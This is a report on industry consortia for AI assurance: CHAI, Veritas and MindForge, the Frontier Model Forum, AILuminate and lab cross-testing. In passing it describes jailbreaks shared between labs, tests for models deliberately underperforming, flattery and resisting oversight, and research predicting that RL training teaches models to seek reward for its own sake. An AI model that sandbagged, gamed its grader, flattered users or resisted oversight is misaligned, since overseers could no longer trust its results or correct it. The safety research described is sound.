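Even a successful contribution would help some members more than others. Renault and Airbus would still need approval under vehicle and aviation law, which the AI Act largely leaves in place. The weld inspector probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act at all, because it checks the car during production and is not one of the car's safety components. Renault has to set its own limit on how many defective welds the inspector may pass.

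## Healthcare and finance: consortia without a shared engineering project

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in the United States and Veritas in Singapore mainly wrote guidance that each hospital or bank would apply to its own systems. Their members had much less shared material to work on than the partners in KI Absicherung, who tested their methods on the same artificial pedestrians, or the members of Confiance.ai, who could work on the same photographs of welds. CHAI also planned a national network of laboratories to test AI products, but dropped the plan in 2025.

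### Who founded CHAI and who pays for it

An American hospital that buys software for predicting heart failure often has only the vendor's figures for how well it works. The software may do worse at the hospital than where the vendor tested it because the patients differ, and few hospitals have the staff to check.

Brian Anderson helped found the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in 2021 while working at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. His slides, titled *Coalition for Health AI (CHAI)*, list Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford and Johns Hopkins among the other founders, and Google and Microsoft among the industry partners. CHAI became a separate non-profit in March 2024, with Anderson as chief executive. It now has nearly 3,000 member organisations and says three-quarters of them describe themselves as industry.

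Members and charitable foundations provide much of CHAI's money. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, the most detailed account of CHAI, reports that founding health systems pledged $1.25 million, but does not make clear whether that was the total or the amount each pledged. Some startups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. In 2024 CHAI also announced membership dues, based on an organisation's type and size, that would buy benefits including access to its laboratory guide and registry.

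### The guide and the model card

CHAI published a draft assurance guide in June 2024. It covers each stage of an AI tool's use, from defining the problem to monitoring the tool in daily practice, and addresses usefulness, fairness, safety, transparency, and privacy and security. A guide this broad can help a hospital ask the right questions, but the hospital still has to decide how many missed cases it will accept from a particular tool.

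The model card briefly describes an AI product, including its training data and training method in general terms. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* compares it to a nutrition label. Vendors and hospitals negotiated the minimum that a card must disclose, and Anderson says vendors do not have to reveal their intellectual property. In arguing for the card, he says that doctors and hospitals need to know what they are buying because they are ultimately liable if a model harms a patient.

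Model cards make products easier to compare, but they don't replace testing. If doctors at a rural hospital read that a vendor trained its model on records from three large city hospitals, they can suspect that the model will do worse on their own patients, but they can't tell how much worse.

### The plan for thirty laboratories

The laboratories were supposed to supply that missing test. CHAI's leaders proposed them in *JAMA* in December 2023, borrowing the idea from industries where independent assessors test products against agreed standards. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The nonprofit teaming up with Mayo on AI transparency*, Anderson explained that members would agree on a testing framework and CHAI would accredit laboratories at places such as Mayo Clinic and Duke to apply it before hospitals adopted a product. He expected about 30 laboratories to open in 2024 and to publish "report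 cards" in a public registry, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*.

Spreading the laboratories across the country made sense because a national average can hide large local differences. If a model finds 90 per cent of heart failure cases in Boston and 70 per cent in New Mexico, a hospital in New Mexico needs to know the 70 per cent figure.

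Biden administration officials supported the idea, partly because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lacked the staff to do such testing itself. In September 2024 the deputy health secretary announced that the government would launch a national network of laboratories. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that he did not know what the announcement meant. A month later, about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas and were still asking who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay for the tests and how poorer hospitals would see the results. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

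CHAI gave up the plan early in 2025 but did not announce the change until June. Anderson now says the founders misjudged demand, because doctors and nurses cared less about testing tools before purchase than about monitoring those already in use. One of the country's best-funded hospitals had told him that overseeing a handful of models already cost it millions of dollars a year. His explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The administration that had promoted the laboratories had just left office, and Fierce Healthcare reports no answer to the question of who would pay.

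One partnership came close to the original idea. Two medical schools, Icahn and Morehouse, gave the company BeeKeeperAI patient records with the names removed. BeeKeeperAI built a secure environment where heart failure models from different vendors could run on those records. Valeo had solved a similar problem in KI Absicherung by giving Intel a lidar model that Intel could run but not read. The American Heart Association and the company Dandelion Health are also working on a laboratory, but only for cardiovascular and related diseases.

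### Should large companies judge their rivals?

Large technology companies and academic hospitals develop medical AI, so a laboratory run by one of them might test a competitor's product. Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, objected in 2025 that nobody should feel compelled to "submit their work for the analysis of their competitors". Julie Yoo of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had earlier warned that big corporations could use safety as a pretext to seize the market. A biased laboratory could favor its own model without falsifying anything, by choosing test patients on whom that model does well or by taking months to review a rival's.

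Anderson replies that CHAI is voluntary and has no regulatory power. Each company gets only one seat in a working group, and the 700 startups among the members outnumber the big technology companies. This is a reasonable defence of how CHAI writes its guidance, though Gizmodo points out that founding partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also had guaranteed seats on a board that advises the directors. The defence is weaker for the laboratories, because a startup whose product is tested by a rival gains nothing from the number of other startups in a working group, and a voluntary test becomes hard to refuse once hospitals start asking for the result.

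The critics had interests too, since Andreessen Horowitz invests in health startups. Their objection is also about who does the testing. It would largely be answered by using laboratories that sell no AI, or by publishing the test protocol and having someone else choose the data. Rivals can test each other's work honestly, as Valeo did with Bosch's autoencoder in KI Absicherung, but that was a research prototype, whereas a startup could have lost its customers over a bad report card in a public registry.

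### Federal officials turn against CHAI

Two federal health officials, one of them from the FDA, were nonvoting members of CHAI's board in 2024. Republican members of Congress complained that the FDA was outsourcing its work to a group that included Google and Microsoft, and both officials left the board that July.

The Trump administration met with CHAI several times in its first months, and Anderson believed relations were good. In October 2025, O'Neill and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, wrote in the *Washington Examiner* that they would not let CHAI operate as an "implicitly government-backed regulator" or make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called CHAI a "cartel". Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI, though Anderson says no hospitals or other care providers did.

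CHAI's closeness to government turned from an asset into a liability within a year. The officials on its board had given the laboratories credibility, but no law or grant agreement committed their successors to the plan. By contrast, EASA, whose experts sit on the aviation committee, has a lasting legal duty to approve aircraft.

### From testing products to certifying hospitals

CHAI now works mainly on how hospitals manage AI. Its most important partner is the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. When the two organisations announced their partnership in June 2025, the Joint Commission (2025) said it aimed to reach more than 80 per cent of US healthcare organisations. They issued voluntary guidance that September. In 2026 CHAI followed with "playbooks", written with more than 100 healthcare organisations, on subjects such as risk assessment, data management and dealing with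 suppliers.

A week later the Joint Commission launched a certificate for the responsible use of AI. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the certificate covers a hospital's governance, data management, efforts to reduce risk and bias, monitoring, and staff training. It does not validate individual AI products. In July 2026 Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital group in New Jersey, became the first to earn the certificate.

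A hospital could therefore hold the certificate while using a model that misses too many patients, although good monitoring should eventually reveal the problem. The FAA had a similar objection to the draft aviation standard. The certificate is still useful, because a hospital that keeps no list of its AI tools can't monitor them.

CHAI is still looking for ways to test the tools themselves. In December 2026 Anderson told Hughes (2026), in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, that the main obstacle for healthcare AI was proving that it works. He discussed state "sandboxes", programmes for testing healthcare AI, as a possible source of that proof, which is the same kind of evidence the laboratories would have provided.

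### Veritas: from principles to a test

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published AI principles in 2018 on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. One is that AI should not systematically disadvantage people or groups unless the bank using it can justify the disadvantage. A bank can't test a credit model against that principle until it decides which groups to compare, how to measure disadvantage and what would justify it.

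The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) announced Veritas in 2019 and brought together more than 25 banks, insurers and technology firms. The first phase dealt with fairness. The bank UOB and the company Element AI worked on credit scoring, while HSBC, the insurer IAG's Firemark Labs and the research body Gradient Institute worked on marketing, according to Finextra's *Monetary Authority of Singapore begins collation of fairness metrics*. The consortium published a general method and case studies. It also published Python code for the credit case, as shown in a presentation by Li (2021).

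In February 2022 the consortium, which by then had 27 members, released an open-source toolkit and five white papers covering all four principles. According to an MAS announcement reprinted by Mondo Visione, a bank using the improved fairness method defines what fairness should mean for the system, identifies the relevant personal attributes of its customers and looks for unintentional bias.

This work was more technical than most of CHAI's, but it wasn't a joint engineering project like KI Absicherung. UOB and HSBC worked on different problems, so neither could check the other's method on the same data.

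### A fairness measure for loans

The numbers in this example are invented. A bank's model decides on loans for 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, which might be two age groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 60 |
| – of whom the model approves | 72 | 45 |
| Applicants who would default | 20 | 40 |
| – of whom the model approves | 6 | 6 |
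| Total approved | 78 | 51 |

The simplest measure compares approval rates, which are 78 per cent for group A and 51 per cent for group B, a gap of 27 percentage points. Even a perfect model, which approved exactly those who would repay, would leave a gap of 20 points. Another measure, equal opportunity, covers only applicants who would repay. The model approves 72 of 80 in group A (90 per cent) and 45 of 60 in group B (75 per cent), a gap of 15 points that would disappear with a perfect model.

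Equal opportunity is therefore the better measure of the model's own mistakes. Someone who thinks group B's lower repayment rate itself results from unfair treatment, for instance in the labour market, may care more about approval rates, and calculation cannot settle which measure to choose.

The bank could close the 15-point gap by lowering the pass mark for group B. Suppose it then approves 54 of the 60 who would repay, but also 12 of the 40 who would default. If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $5,000, the nine extra good loans earn $9,000 and the six extra defaults cost $30,000, a net loss of $21,000. The bank might cite this loss to justify leaving the gap, or look for better data on group B so that the model makes fewer mistakes. Setting a different pass mark for each group also means using a personal attribute in the decision, which the principles also require a bank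 to justify.

With real data, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it has to estimate some of the numbers in the table. The sample is also small. With only 80 and 60 creditworthy applicants, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 28 points, so the model could be almost fair or very unfair. The principles do not specify an acceptable gap and, like ISO/PAS 8800, leave the acceptance criterion to the company.

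### MindForge and the risk guidelines

A credit model gives each applicant a score, which makes groups easy to compare. Generative AI is harder to test this way because it writes free text, and agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks on its own. MAS started Project MindForge in 2023 to address the risks of generative AI. According to Rajah & Tann's *MAS Project MindForge*, the first phase brought together six banks, including DBS, Citi and HSBC, with Google Cloud, Microsoft and Accenture. They produced a white paper on risks and a general, vendor-neutral design for generative AI systems.

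The second phase had 24 members, including insurers and asset managers, and also covered agentic and older kinds of AI. In November 2025 it produced a handbook for executives, and in March 2026 a more detailed one on putting risk management into practice. Yeo (2026), in *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*, reports that the toolkit includes case studies from leading firms. These show other banks how a competitor organises its controls, but they are less useful for judging whether the controls work, since the firms are describing their own systems.

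MAS was writing its own guidelines on AI risk at the same time. It published a draft on 13 November 2025 and the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines cover all kinds of AI and apply to every financial institution in Singapore. Boards and senior managers must oversee the risks, and firms remain accountable for AI they buy from others. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives October 2027 as the date for the parts on oversight and risk management systems, and October 2028 for those on controls over an AI system's life cycle and on staff and resources.

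It is unclear how much the consortium shaped the guidelines. Fintech News Singapore reports that the guidelines build on MAS's 2024 review of AI at major banks and on discussions with financial institutions, which would have included some MindForge members. The executive handbook and the draft guidelines came out in the same month, and the handbooks are to be updated to match MAS's guidelines. MAS therefore probably influenced the consortium at least as much as the consortium influenced MAS.

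MAS began developing safeguards for AI agents with the financial industry in 2026 and plans to ask firms in 2027 what further guidance they need, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026).

### The convener and the audience

MAS, which supervises Singapore's banks, convened the consortium, so the banks knew from the start whose approval mattered. A bank that helped write the handbook could reasonably expect its own controls to resemble what MAS would later ask for. CHAI had to persuade thousands of hospitals, their suppliers and two successive US administrations, none of which was obliged to accept a laboratory's report.

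Because of MAS's double role, members may hesitate to tell their supervisor that an expectation is impractical. Both roles can even fall to the same official. ASIFMA (2026), an association of financial firms, addressed its comments on the draft guidelines to Alan Lim, who heads MAS's AI office. *MAS' Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus* (Tan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Lim also became interim head of the institute, a new body through which firms are to share good practice in AI. Critics of CHAI feared that companies would capture the regulator, but in Singapore the greater risk is perhaps that nobody independent of the regulator examines the method.

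Public evidence of use is limited in both countries. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI*, the Veritas members planned in 2022 to run pilots and include their toolkit in a government testing framework. These plans are not evidence that banks changed any lending decisions. From 2027, the guidelines give firms a stronger reason to use the handbooks, although firms may meet MAS's expectations in other ways.

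Hackensack Meridian's certificate is firmer evidence in one respect, because an outside body examined the hospital group. Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026) reports that the review traced every AI tool much as inspectors do in an ordinary hospital survey. But the Joint Commission awarded the certificate under its own standards, which are aligned with CHAI's playbooks, so the certificate doesn't establish that Hackensack Meridian used the playbooks. It also doesn't give patients an error rate for any of the tools.

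## Joint bodies of the frontier labs

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, began organising joint safety work in 2023. Like CHAI's playbooks, most of their joint output advises each company on how to examine its own systems. The labs have also exchanged attack methods in confidence, paid for outside research and, in 2025, tested each other's models.

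### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is a non-profit that focuses on the most severe risks, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, a member must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work and intend to contribute. The six members do not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

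The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. KI Absicherung spent more than four times as much per year, but its budget covered the partners' engineers, while the Forum's revenue presumably leaves out the time members' experts contribute. The annual report gives no staff number, but the Forum can't employ many people to run experiments on this budget. Each member has one seat on the board, and most of the directors work in policy or public affairs.

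The Frontier Model Forum has four workstreams. Two deal with biological risks and cyberattacks, and a third with protecting AI models from theft and tampering. The fourth deals with "frontier AI frameworks", the documents in which companies describe how they plan to manage severe risks. By the end of July 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. The Forum has published nothing comparable to the images and detectors from KI Absicherung, on which all of that project's partners could try their methods.

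### Sharing attacks and warnings

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats to frontier models and dangers from them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.
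- **Threats**, such as signs that a particular group is trying to steal or manipulate a model.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a new model's ability to help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own.

The agreement also limits the recipient to nine uses of the information, all related to safety or security. If Microsoft finds a jailbreak that makes its model explain how to produce a nerve agent, it can pass the prompt to OpenAI. OpenAI may then use the prompt to test its own model and train it to resist the jailbreak, but may not use the information to build a better commercial product. The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements to protect members' intellectual property and comply with competition law.

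In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Its *Progress Update* adds that the Forum had used the agreement to develop evaluation data and guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. This is probably the Forum's most practical joint work, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and a lab that hears about it from another member can fix its own model before anyone exploits the flaw.

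The report does not include how many vulnerabilities the members shared, how quickly they shared them, or how many led to a fix. In May the Forum wrote of "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but named none. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but the Forum could still publish totals, or the share of reported vulnerabilities that recipients had fixed within a month. Without such figures, outsiders have only the members' word that the arrangement works. Sharing is also voluntary, so members can withhold embarrassing discoveries.

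The Forum wants to keep this exchange separate from compulsory reports to governments. It argues that companies will share less if a warning to a competitor can trigger a legal duty to report. The concern is reasonable for near misses, though the members also have an interest in keeping such duties narrow. As of February the exchange still included only the six members, and the Forum planned a trial with other frontier companies.

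### How to test for dangerous capabilities

The Forum's most detailed account of a common test method is the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). It describes three ways to find out whether a model has a dangerous capability before the developer adds safeguards:

| Assessment | What the lab does | Example for biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compares the new model with one it has already assessed | Both models answer the same biology questions |
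| Bottleneck | Tests for a skill that attackers lack, according to experts | The model helps a novice follow a laboratory procedure |
| Threat simulation | Has people attempt a safe imitation of the whole task | Novices work through the main steps, some with the model and some without |

A lab generally moves to the next assessment when the quicker one can't rule out the danger. Comparing benchmark scores takes days, while a bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold can take up to a couple of weeks.

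Much of the advice on measurement is specific enough for an engineer at a new lab to follow. The lab should test a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions, because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. Testers should check that the test questions did not appear in the training data and that the model is not deliberately underperforming. They should give the model the tools an attacker would have. The lab should leave a margin in its estimate of the model's capabilities, because users often find better ways of prompting a model within months of its release.

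Each lab still has to interpret the results. The Forum suggests that a bottleneck remains if a novice using the model performs "well below expert level". Suppose experts score 60 per cent on a test and novices with the model score 45. One lab could call this well below expert level and release the model, while another could order a threat simulation.

The Forum's guidance on comparing models leaves a similar gap. The Forum says a modest improvement over an assessed model may be acceptable if the model is far from a dangerous threshold. But if five successive models each score three points higher than the last, the fifth is 12 points above the first, so the lab has to compare each new model with the most recent one it assessed thoroughly. Many developers may set an increase or a time limit that triggers a full assessment, but the Forum doesn't recommend a figure for either.

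Threat simulations come closest to measuring the actual risk, but they need many participants. In a hypothetical study, 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 10 of 50 with it. The success rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so the model may have made no difference or more than tripled the success rate. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would require about 385 people in each group.

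For this reason, the Forum suggests that labs might run such studies periodically for the whole field and apply the results to representative models. A shared study would make sense because one group of 770 novices could serve six companies, but the results would quickly become outdated if the next models were much more capable.

The Forum is more hesitant about preregistration, in which testers write down their method and scoring before seeing results. This prevents a lab from changing the pass mark after its model has failed. The Forum says preregistration "may sometimes be undesirable" because testers often discover flaws in a new experiment only while running it. Labs could still preregister the test and then explain any changes, as medical researchers do.

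### Where the members' thresholds differ

A capability threshold states what a model must be able to do before the developer takes extra precautions. In February 2026 the Forum compared its members' thresholds for cyberattacks. The table shortens some of the entries in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which describe the position in January:

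| Company | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help for a moderately skilled attacker to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta (first of three) | Automated break-in, from start to finish, to a well-protected corporate network |
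| Microsoft ("high") | Meaningful help for a low-to-medium skilled attacker to carry out highly disruptive attacks |
| OpenAI ("high") | Automation of whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or of finding and exploiting relevant vulnerabilities |

The Forum sees an emerging consensus on two dangers, substantial help for non-experts and attacks that need no human. The companies do seem to share these concerns, but their thresholds can lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose a model finds new vulnerabilities and writes working attacks for a moderately skilled user, but can't break into a whole corporate network by itself. It would probably cross Amazon's threshold but not the one listed for Meta.

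Words such as "significant", "material" and "meaningful" leave further room for judgment. The Forum acknowledges this and says it may be useful to agree on what "significant" help means. That would require an acceptance criterion, which is even harder to set here than for self-driving cars. A carmaker can start from the number of accidents that human drivers cause, but there is no comparable statistic for attacks that a language model has made possible.

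The companies also use different tests. The Forum lists nine public cyber benchmarks that members cite in their technical documents, and only two appear in more than one company's documents. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta cite Cybench, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cite SWE-bench Verified, which tests ordinary software engineering. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that customers and regulators would struggle to compare the labs' results. The Forum adds that labs give their models different tools and prompts during tests, so even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable.

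### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, which the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up in October 2023. The annual report puts the fund at $12 million, while the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists "$10 million+". The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund until it announced its own closure in June 2025.

In the first round, the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients for tests of biological risks, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI. A second round in November 2025 gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients and added cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The average grant across both rounds was about $400,000, enough for a small team to build a test but probably not for a large study of novices in laboratories.

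The best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test by the research group SecureBio. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virus research, and many are built around original photographs and microscope images. Testing practical problems is more informative than testing textbook knowledge, because a failed experiment is one of the obstacles a novice would face. SecureBio makes the questions available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

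Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. When the annual report appeared, the prompts were still unreleased, pending a review of whether they could help an attacker. The fund has thus produced tests that several labs can use, which the Forum's reports alone do not provide, but each lab must still decide which score is too high.

### AILuminate: a shared benchmark

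MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for benchmarks of computing speed, has gone further towards a common test with AILuminate, which measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) names Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm among the companies in the working group, alongside academics and civil society representatives. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the companies it names.

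*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 categories of hazard: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, intellectual property, privacy, defamation, hate, sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as health and law. Each test consists of one prompt and one answer.

The official test for version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark used about 12,000 secret prompts, and developers could practise on a separate set. Secrecy keeps developers from tuning their chatbots to the test, a problem that Willers and colleagues described for car software. MLCommons used an automatic evaluator, built by combining several open safety evaluators, to judge whether each answer broke the benchmark's rules.

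The benchmark grades systems mainly by comparing them with a reference system based on small, openly available models. In this example, the reference system breaks the rules on 360 of 12,000 prompts, or 3 per cent, a figure invented for illustration.

| Grade | Rule | Bad answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1 per cent bad answers | 0–12 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 13–179 |
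| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 180–540 |
| Fair | Up to 3 times the reference rate | 541–1,080 |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Over 1,080 |

A chatbot with 150 bad answers therefore earns "Very Good". If MLCommons later adopted a better reference system with only 120 bad answers, the same chatbot would give bad answers at 1.25 times the reference rate and drop to "Good". A relative grade makes products easy to compare, but a buyer who wants to know whether 150 bad answers are acceptable needs an absolute limit, which only the top grade contains.

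The top grade also requires a very accurate evaluator. If the evaluator wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless answers as harmful, a perfect chatbot would appear to give 60 bad answers and could not earn "Excellent". An evaluator that misses harmful answers would make the grades too generous.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) recounts how the developers of version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark listed weaknesses that could give users a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on them for version 1.0. They found many more weaknesses in the following months and recorded even those they could not fix. Such a public list helps anyone who wants to cite the benchmark in a safety case.

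According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the current version is 1.1, which still covers only single exchanges. Results are available in English and French. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. MLCommons has since added a separate jailbreak benchmark and is working on one for AI agents. The agent benchmark matters most for frontier labs because an agent can give harmless answers throughout a task and still delete the wrong files.

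### Work convened by governments

In February 2024 the US standards agency NIST set up a consortium for its new AI Safety Institute, with more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. The Frontier Model Forum joined as a founding member. The consortium was meant to develop guidelines and tests for AI, and it brought the labs together with people who used or independently studied their models.

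In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". It is unclear how much the consortium has achieved since. The Forum's publications page records that the Forum joined the consortium in 2024 but lists no joint product. The page also lists several comments the Forum submitted on drafts and questions from NIST and CAISI, the latest in March 2026, but the Forum could have submitted these without a consortium. CAISI also tests frontier models itself, so the government now acts partly as an examiner.

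The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds outside research on keeping advanced AI systems safe and under control. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from public, philanthropic and company backers, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and the total rose to £27 million.

Like the SNP Consortium, the arrangement lets rivals support the same work without showing each other their models. But outside researchers may lack access to the models and training methods that an alignment technique would eventually have to work on.

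### Labs working directly together

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic looked for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and resisting oversight. It found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved better than its own models in many respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests.

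OpenAI tested whether Anthropic's Claude models made up facts. In one test, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Which is safer depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one model answers 25 correctly and 5 incorrectly, while another answers 55 correctly and 40 incorrectly. The second model gives 30 more right answers but 35 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 86 per cent as much harm as a right answer does good.

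Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's finished products, much as Valeo had tested Bosch's autoencoder, and each company published unflattering results about its own models. But both companies had developed their tests mainly on their own models, so a rival's model could do badly because the test didn't suit it. The exercise also covered only models that were already public. Testing a model earlier would be more useful for deciding whether to release it, but would show a competitor an unreleased product.

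Labs can cooperate more easily on theory. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The paper offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning, in which training rewards a model's successful attempts. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

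As a simplified example, suppose a lab can run 10,000 practice attempts. If it divides them among ten tasks, the model gets 1,000 attempts at each and can learn a separate solution for every task. Ten attempts at each of 1,000 tasks are too few to learn many separate solutions, but a general habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn rewards in all 10,000 attempts. Varied training, which developers use to make a model more broadly capable, could therefore also teach it to produce whatever the grader rewards.

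This research is precompetitive in the strict sense, because every lab that uses reinforcement learning can apply the result and nobody sells it. It doesn't yet provide a pass-or-fail test for models. Labs would first have to check the prediction on their own large training runs, whose details they normally keep secret.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Cooperation with outsiders also depends on what individual researchers are allowed to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

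The three researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

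The public accounts don't establish what information the researchers passed on or which rule they broke, so it is unclear who was right. If OpenAI is right, the case shows that even experienced safety staff can misjudge or ignore the limits on sharing. If the researchers are right, a company can punish researchers for the contact with evaluators that it hired them to maintain. Either way, other employees now have a reason to share less when unsure. An agreement that specified in advance who may see what, as KI Absicherung's did for its results, would reduce that uncertainty. The Forum's information-sharing agreement would not have done so, because it covered exchanges between member companies and METR is not a member.

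### Plans for a standards authority

In late 2026 the labs moved from sharing advice towards setting rules, with a plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a joint standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation of the plan on 15 September. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

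*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The comparison is incomplete because FINRA works under a federal regulator and can fine or expel brokers, while nobody has yet explained how the new authority would enforce its standards.

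Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that a draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

As of September, the planners had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or whom the standards would cover. Some of them doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models, but they had not settled how to divide the work with it. They did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, though these developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would make it harder for competitors, especially open-model developers,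 to take part in setting the standards, and CHAI faced much the same objection over its laboratories.

Other joint commitments have been more general. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of the ten Dumfries House Principles for responsible AI development. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them after King Charles III invited companies to a meeting in Scotland, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

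*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The companies may therefore have to choose auditors before the new authority can certify any, and the auditors may start work before the labs have agreed on which tests a model must pass.

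## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Economists studied research consortia long before any existed for AI assurance. Their best-known case is SEMATECH, which 14 American chipmakers founded in 1987 because they were losing market share to Japanese rivals. The US Defense Department paid just under half of SEMATECH's annual budget of about $200 million. Each member contributed 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and members lent SEMATECH more than half of its 400 technical staff. SEMATECH worked on the machines and methods that every member needed to make chips, but did not design or sell chips itself.

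### SEMATECH and research spending

A consortium can raise or lower its members' research spending. Five companies that would each spend $10 million testing the same machine could instead test it once, pay $2 million each, and learn as much. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, call this "sharing". Under what they call "commitment", companies agree to pay for research that helps the whole industry but that none would do alone, so total spending rises. In their view, only commitment justifies a subsidy, because companies already have good reason to share costs.

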